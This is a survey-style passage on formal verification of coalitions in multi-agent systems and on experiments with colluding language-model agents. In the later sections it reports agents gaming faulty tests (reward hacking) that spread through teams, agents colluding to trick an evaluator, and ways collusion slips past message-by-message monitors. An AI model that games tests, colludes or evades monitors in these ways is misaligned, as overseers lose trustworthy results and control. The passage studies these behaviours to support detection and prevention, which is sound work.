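| Can a voter safely disobey? (4 voters) | 50,625 | 0.12 s | 0.94 s | 0.12 s |
| Can the declarer win? (4 cards per player) | 534,722 | 2.6 s | 172 s | Unfinished after 48 hours |
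| The same question with 5 cards per player | 2,443,467 | 32 minutes | 76 hours | Unfinished after 48 hours |

The two approximations agreed in all these cases, so together they gave a conclusive answer every time. Their running times exclude building the model, which took 14 seconds with four voters and 44 minutes in the largest bridge game.

The approximations helped most when the agent had a winning strategy. In the third row, the agent had none, and MCMAS determined this in 0.12 seconds, including setup. An exact search may therefore be good enough in some cases to show that an agent has no winning strategy.

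The approximations agreed less often when the declarer was absent-minded and did not see cards until the end of each trick. With three cards per player, they gave the same answer in 80% of 20 random deals. In the other deals, the declarer could win with full information, but the lower approximation did not find a winning strategy that the declarer could follow with its limited information.

### Merging states

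The verifier can also reduce the work by merging similar states into groups and checking the smaller model. To overestimate a coalition's power, it assumes the coalition can force a step from a group if the coalition can force it from at least one state in the group. To underestimate that power, it requires the coalition to be able to force the step from every state in the group. If the two results differ, the answer is "unknown", and the verifier can split some groups and try again.

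Logics with more than two truth values can express such results directly. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) extends ATL* to many systems of truth values and shows that this kind of merging is a special case. Extra values also help when a model combines conflicting reports, or when a monitor has observed only the beginning of a run.

For many formulas, a program can translate a check with more than two truth values into ordinary yes-or-no checks, which existing model checkers can run. If the values are "false", "unknown" and "true", one check treats "unknown" as true and another treats it as false. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of truth values.

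Malvone reviews related methods for agents with memory. Some approximate the problem with full information or limited memory, and others combine model checking with monitoring of the running system. He notes that this work does not identify a specific class of systems for which the problem becomes decidable. A verifier may therefore refine its model many times and still get the answer "unknown".

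### What current tools can check

MCMAS takes a description of each agent's local states and actions and, like MOCHA, stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. It can check ATL formulas for agents that see everything, and it can search for uniform strategies. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) describes that search as going through all uniform strategies.

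Newer tools are designed to search more selectively. STV combines the two approximations with a search that prioritizes strategies with fewer possible outcomes. Jamroga and Kurpiewski propose starting from a winning full-information strategy and changing it step by step to reduce conflicts, where it prescribes different actions in states that look alike to the agent. If no conflicts remain, the agent can carry out the strategy; otherwise, the check is inconclusive. In their experiments, when each observation left only a few possible states, this method found winning strategies that other methods missed.

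ATL*AS (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) is the first tool built for the whole of ATL*. It combines the system being checked with an automaton that tracks whether a run satisfies the temporal formula. This produces a game between two players, one for the coalition and one for everyone else. Each position has a number, and the smallest number that occurs infinitely often decides the winner.

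The tool assumes that agents see and remember everything. It outperformed earlier tools on artificial benchmarks, and its checks were faster when runs were finite. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also applied it to a computer network with an attacker and several defenders. Because the tool treats any coalition as one player, its results can serve as overestimates of what coalitions with private observations can achieve.

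Other tools analyze equilibria. EVE, the tool from *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, checks which LTL properties hold in the Nash equilibria of a system, so it considers deviations by single agents. PRISM-games handles probabilistic systems. Its users divide the agents into coalitions, and the tool treats each coalition as one player, so a stable result for one division does not rule out deviations by a different group.

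### Searching for a dangerous coalition

With most of these tools, the user has to name the coalition. Ferrando and Malvone's *How to Find Good Coalitions to Achieve Strategic Objectives* extends MCMAS to search for coalitions that can achieve a given goal. The user can set a minimum and maximum coalition size and specify which agents must or must not be in the same coalition. The program lists all coalitions that meet these conditions and runs MCMAS on each.

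They tested it on trains that need a controller's permission to pass through a gate. The goal was for a train to enter the gate. With ten trains and one controller, the results were as follows (the second column is our own count):

| Coalitions allowed | Coalitions to check | Coalitions that succeed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 agents | 66 | 10 | 12 s |
| Up to 3 agents | 231 | 55 | 41 s |
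| Up to 4 agents | 561 | 175 | 100 s |
| All | 2,047 | 1,023 | 382 s |

Each check took just under 0.2 seconds, so almost all the difference in time came from the number of coalitions. A full search with 20 trains would take more than four days, even if the larger model did not slow down each check.

Monotonicity could have made most of these checks unnecessary. The ten successful pairs each consist of the controller and one train, and every larger coalition that contains such a pair can also succeed. The other larger coalitions contain only trains, and one check on all ten trains together rules them out. So 67 checks would be enough to identify all 1,023 successful coalitions.

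Catta, Ferrando and Malvone's *Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic* extends ATL with operators that quantify over coalitions. One operator, ⟨⟨≤n⟩⟩φ, means that some coalition of at most n agents can bring about φ. The requirement that no coalition of up to three agents can force harm is written ¬⟨⟨≤3⟩⟩F harm. In ordinary ATL, this takes a separate formula for each such coalition. Catta and colleagues prove that the new logic is no more expressive than ATL, but that its formulas can be exponentially shorter. When agents have full information and the model is given as a full table, model checking is in Δ₂P.

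By our own argument, deciding whether some coalition of at most n agents can force an outcome is NP-complete when n is part of the input, even if agents take turns and see everything. The problem is in NP because the verifier can check a proposed coalition in linear time. To show that it is NP-hard, suppose a document has to pass several desks. At each desk, the clerks on duty take turns, and each can either approve the document, which sends it to the next desk, or leave the decision to the next clerk. If nobody at a desk approves the document, the system rejects it.

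A coalition can force approval exactly when it has at least one member at every desk. The same clerk may serve at several desks, so finding the smallest such coalition means finding the fewest clerks who cover all the desks. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. The earlier method of removing members one at a time is quick but can miss the smallest coalition. If the designer fixes a maximum size, such as three, a program can try all coalitions of that size in polynomial time.

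## What has been tried on systems of AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads messages and tool results and chooses what to do next. Researchers have studied collusion among these agents mostly through experiments and have rarely used the coalition checks described so far. Two papers from 2026 point to this gap.

### Coalition questions still to be asked

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, reviewed 121 works to find where logic and verification could help protect public information. None of these works addresses whether k fake accounts acting together can force an outcome on a platform, whatever its moderation policy. Kekatos and colleagues note that this is a model-checking problem for ATL and list MCMAS as a suitable tool. Their search followed citations up to 31 August 2026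 and was not exhaustive, so other work may address this question.

Writing a finite model of the ranking algorithm and of everything an account can do may be harder than the computation. The review gives the complexity as doubly exponential, but that is the complexity of ATL*. Whether some accounts can push a post to the top of a ranking is an ATL question, which takes linear time on a full table of transitions if agents see everything. By our own argument, if the platform treats all accounts alike, any k accounts have the same power, so a verifier needs one check per coalition size rather than one per coalition. Since k + 1 accounts can force whatever k accounts can, the verifier can find the smallest dangerous size by binary search, which takes 20 checks for a million accounts.

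Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, avoid building such a model. They place a program between negotiating agents to check each message before delivering it. For example, the program sends back an offer with the wrong turn number and hides bids from other bidders until an auction closes. They chose these checks over full model checking because checks on a live system must run quickly, and they accept that the checks prove nothing about the full state space.

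In one of their experiments, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which no bidder can gain by misstating its value. With each of two Llama models, the agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions. The winner always bid exactly 90 with one model, but did so only once with the other, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. An inexact bid doesn't change what the winner pays as long as it stays above the second-highest bid. Still, the experiment shows that a trained model may not bid its true value even when doing so is provably its best strategy.

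Checking messages one at a time can also miss collusion. In our own variation on this auction, the agents with values 90 and 65 agree beforehand that the one with value 65 will bid 40. Every message still obeys the rules, but the winner pays 40 instead of 65, and the two agents can share the 25 they save.

### From a language model to a finite model

A model checker needs a finite description of what agents can do and observe. Language-model agents act by writing text, and their next action may depend on everything in their context, the text the model reads before it answers. A context of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can have 10^500,000 different contents. This number is finite, so the problem is decidable in principle if the context is bounded and the agents have no outside memory, but no program could search through them all.

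*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, points out that checking ATL takes polynomial time only under full information. Language-model agents don't fit that assumption well because they don't see one another's reasoning. The full-information check is still sound, however, for proving that agents cannot force harm.

Existing tools get a finite model by leaving out the language model's reasoning. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify as a tool that models the software connecting the agents as a finite-state machine, lets the language model give any answer at each step, and then checks LTL properties. *Agentproof* (2026) automatically extracts workflow graphs from four popular agent frameworks and checks properties such as whether a workflow can reach a destructive tool. It takes less than a second on graphs of up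 to 5,000 nodes. In 18 selected workflows, it found that missing human approvals and dead ends were common. It doesn't prove anything about the content of the language model's answers.

Neither tool checks coalitions explicitly, but by our argument, a check of this kind can still rule out harm through collusion. If the finite-state machine allows each language model to give any answer, its runs include everything the agents could do by working together. A proof that no run reaches harm is therefore an inability check on the coalition of all agents and on every smaller coalition. It also covers strategies the agents have not yet learned. As before, this works only for outcomes that should never happen.

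Other projects use Lean, a programming language with a built-in checker for mathematical proofs. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies that the steps of a workflow fit together, under assumptions that the user states. On difficult programming and reading tasks, workflows that passed this check outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94%. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses Lean to prove that a monitor for running workflows is correct. Such a monitor checks only the run it observes, not what agents could do in other runs.

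All these guarantees cover the model, which may differ from the real system. For example, the two agents that each see half of a safe's code pass the inability check if the model has no channel between them, but they can open the real safe if both can write to the same file. Kekatos and colleagues call this kind of failure model mismatch. An inability check is sound only if the model includes every action and channel the agents could use, even unintended ones.

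Profitable deviations are harder to model than abilities. An ability check considers every strategy, so the verifier needs to know only the agents' tools, permissions and observations. To check for profitable deviations, the verifier also needs to know the strategies the agents actually follow and a payoff for each agent. A trained network defines a strategy, but nobody can write it out as a small finite-state machine, and the verifier has to guess the network's payoffs.

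A recent incident shows how such a guess could go wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. If the model had given each agent a payoff only for finishing its own run, a strong Nash test would not have counted this as a profitable deviation, because the agents that ended their runs lost. A test that counts a deviation when any member of the coalition gains could have detected it.

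Ability checks assume that everyone outside the coalition resists it, but language-model agents may believe a false message or copy what they see. A cautious verifier can treat as a suspect any agent that others might persuade. The trusted defender can then be an ordinary program, such as a payment gate that requires a human signature. The verifier can read the program's code to confirm that it follows its strategy.

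### Measuring collusion in a cooperative team

Experiments need no model of how an agent chooses, because they test trained agents directly. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a test system in which agents share a task, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then act. Each agent i receives a known share rᵢ of the team's reward, so an auditor can calculate what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

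The main measure of collusion in actions starts from each agent's regret:

δᵢ(x) = max_(xᵢ′) rᵢ(xᵢ′, x_−i) − rᵢ(x).

Here x is the joint action the agents took, and xᵢ′ is any action agent i could have taken while the others kept theirs. Regret is the most agent i could have gained by deviating alone. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. A second measure, overall regret, is the difference between the best possible team reward and the reward the team got. A language model also reads the conversations and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

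In the payment system that needs two presses, suppose agents 1 and 2 press and agent 3 holds. Agents 1 and 2 have no regret, but agent 3 could have gained 2 by pressing, so the coalition's advantage is 2. If agent 3 presses too, nobody has any regret and the advantage drops to 0, although agents 1 and 2 are still forcing the release. The measure compares how well the two groups did given what everyone else chose, but it doesn't show whether the members could have gained more by changing their actions together.

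Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those from runs in which all messages were public. They tested 19 models, first without instructing them to collude and then instructing them to maximise the pair's joint reward.

| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction to collude | Instruction to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
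| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The figure of 11 models is weak evidence that agents collude without being told to. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in about half of the models by chance. The advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on actions. The collusion rating rose by 0.51 on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a private channel reliably leads to collusive messages but not to gains from actions.

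Even the messages are open to interpretation. In one that Nakamura and colleagues print from the runs without an instruction, an agent claims a task and suggests that its partner choose another to avoid duplicates, as honest coworkers might. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain a significant advantage in 50 repeated runs, but the researchers had picked it for the follow-up because its first result was high.

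A coalition's power depended on its members. In the hospital task, one agent controls the shared supplies. When coalitions that included this agent tried to harm the team even at their own expense, normalised overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. Coalitions of hospital departments reached between 0.13 and 0.2 with GPT models and only 0.07 with Kimi K2, about the same as without sabotage. An ability check could identify such a powerful position before the system runs.

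The auditors knew which agents formed the coalition, but a real auditor may not. We argue that finding the coalition with the greatest advantage would still be easy. Advantage depends only on each agent's own regret, so for any given size, the coalition with the greatest advantage consists of the agents with the lowest regret, and sorting the agents by regret once is enough to find it. But low regret does not prove that agents coordinated, because some may have chosen well independently.

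### Why testing agents in isolation can mislead

Agents can also influence one another without any plan. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

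Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents using the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, in teams of 4 or 16. Each agent could open a file with its teammates' code from the previous round, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

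In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect depends on the model, so testing one model gives little information about another.

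Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated too. Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. No work was labelled "accepted", yet 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, the share of all agents that cheated had risen from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

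Testing an agent in isolation covers only the observation histories in which it has no teammates. The models had the same weights in both settings, so their strategies hadn't changed, but in teams they encountered histories that the isolated test had missed. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others.

A formal single-agent check would have given a warning here. Each agent could cheat without help, so each would have failed an ability check. If the payoff is getting code accepted, honest work isn't a Nash equilibrium, because each agent gains by cheating alone. The low rate of cheating in isolation was misleading because it measures how an agent behaves in one setting, not what it could do or gain.

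Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such chains begin in ordinary work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread among a real group of agents through a message board. It is unclear how much the board contributed, because the agents probably would not have found it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

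### Collusion that is itself an equilibrium

Sometimes the formal single-agent check gives false reassurance. Duclaux and colleagues study two agents that are supposed to report each other's misconduct. If each is tempted to report but both are better off when neither does, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means staying silent. Mutual cooperation is then collusion against the designer. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

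| | Agent 2 stays silent | Agent 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 stays silent** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 reports** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the agents simply choose actions, collusion is unstable, because either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by reporting. Collusion can be stable if each agent is a program that reads the other's code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this setting in 2004 and called a Nash equilibrium between such programs a program equilibrium. One of his programs stays silent if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise reports. When two copies meet, each gets 2. If one agent switches to any other program, the remaining copy detects the difference and reports, which leaves the deviator with at most 0. Neither agent can gain by deviating alone, so the colluding pair passes a check for Nash equilibrium.

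We add that a coalition test doesn't help, because the strong Nash test accepts the colluding pair and rejects the pair the designer intended. No outcome gives both agents more than 2, so the colluding pair is a strong Nash equilibrium. The intended programs, which always report, form a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, since both agents gain by switching to the colluding program together.

Both tests measure whether behaviour is stable, and stable collusion is worse than unstable collusion, so the verifier must separately check whether the outcome is acceptable, for example with an E-Nash question about the property "neither agent reports". The model must also include what the agents know about each other. A verifier who modelled the agents only as choosing between silence and reporting would wrongly expect the collusion to collapse.

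Programs can collude without having identical code. A program called DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, both copies find it and cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if the proof system can show that a statement is true whenever it has a short enough proof, then the statement does have a proof.

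Duclaux and colleagues define a specific proof system for these programs and verify their results in Lean, in about 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean's checker verifies every proof regardless of who wrote it. They also solved an open problem about DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The argument has three steps:

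1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so when the two meet, they must take opposite actions.
3. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so it cannot be the only one to do so. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Some pairings remain unresolved because nobody knows how long a proof must be to show that another proof search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that such proofs exceed the length limit, then repeated the experiments assuming that they fit.

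In these experiments, eight programs met at random, and those with higher payoffs became more common. When every program could read the others' code, all simulated populations ended in full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a signal about which program it faced. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the other program exactly. A program cooperated only if it judged the other likely enough to be one it would cooperate with.

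Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 80% and the signal described the other program's behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When programs required a probability of 50%, the threshold fell to 0.14, or to 0.07 if the signal described the other program's code. When they required certainty, they cooperated only at full transparency. Under the opposite assumption about proof lengths, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

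These results suggest that designers could make collusion harder by limiting what agents learn about one another. Duclaux and colleagues expect a similar effect in language models but have not tested it. They prove that if each agent can change its action without changing what the other observes, the only equilibrium outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the original game. In the reporting example, that leaves only mutual reporting. This condition can hold when agents know each other only from test results, because an agent may behave differently on inputs outside the test.
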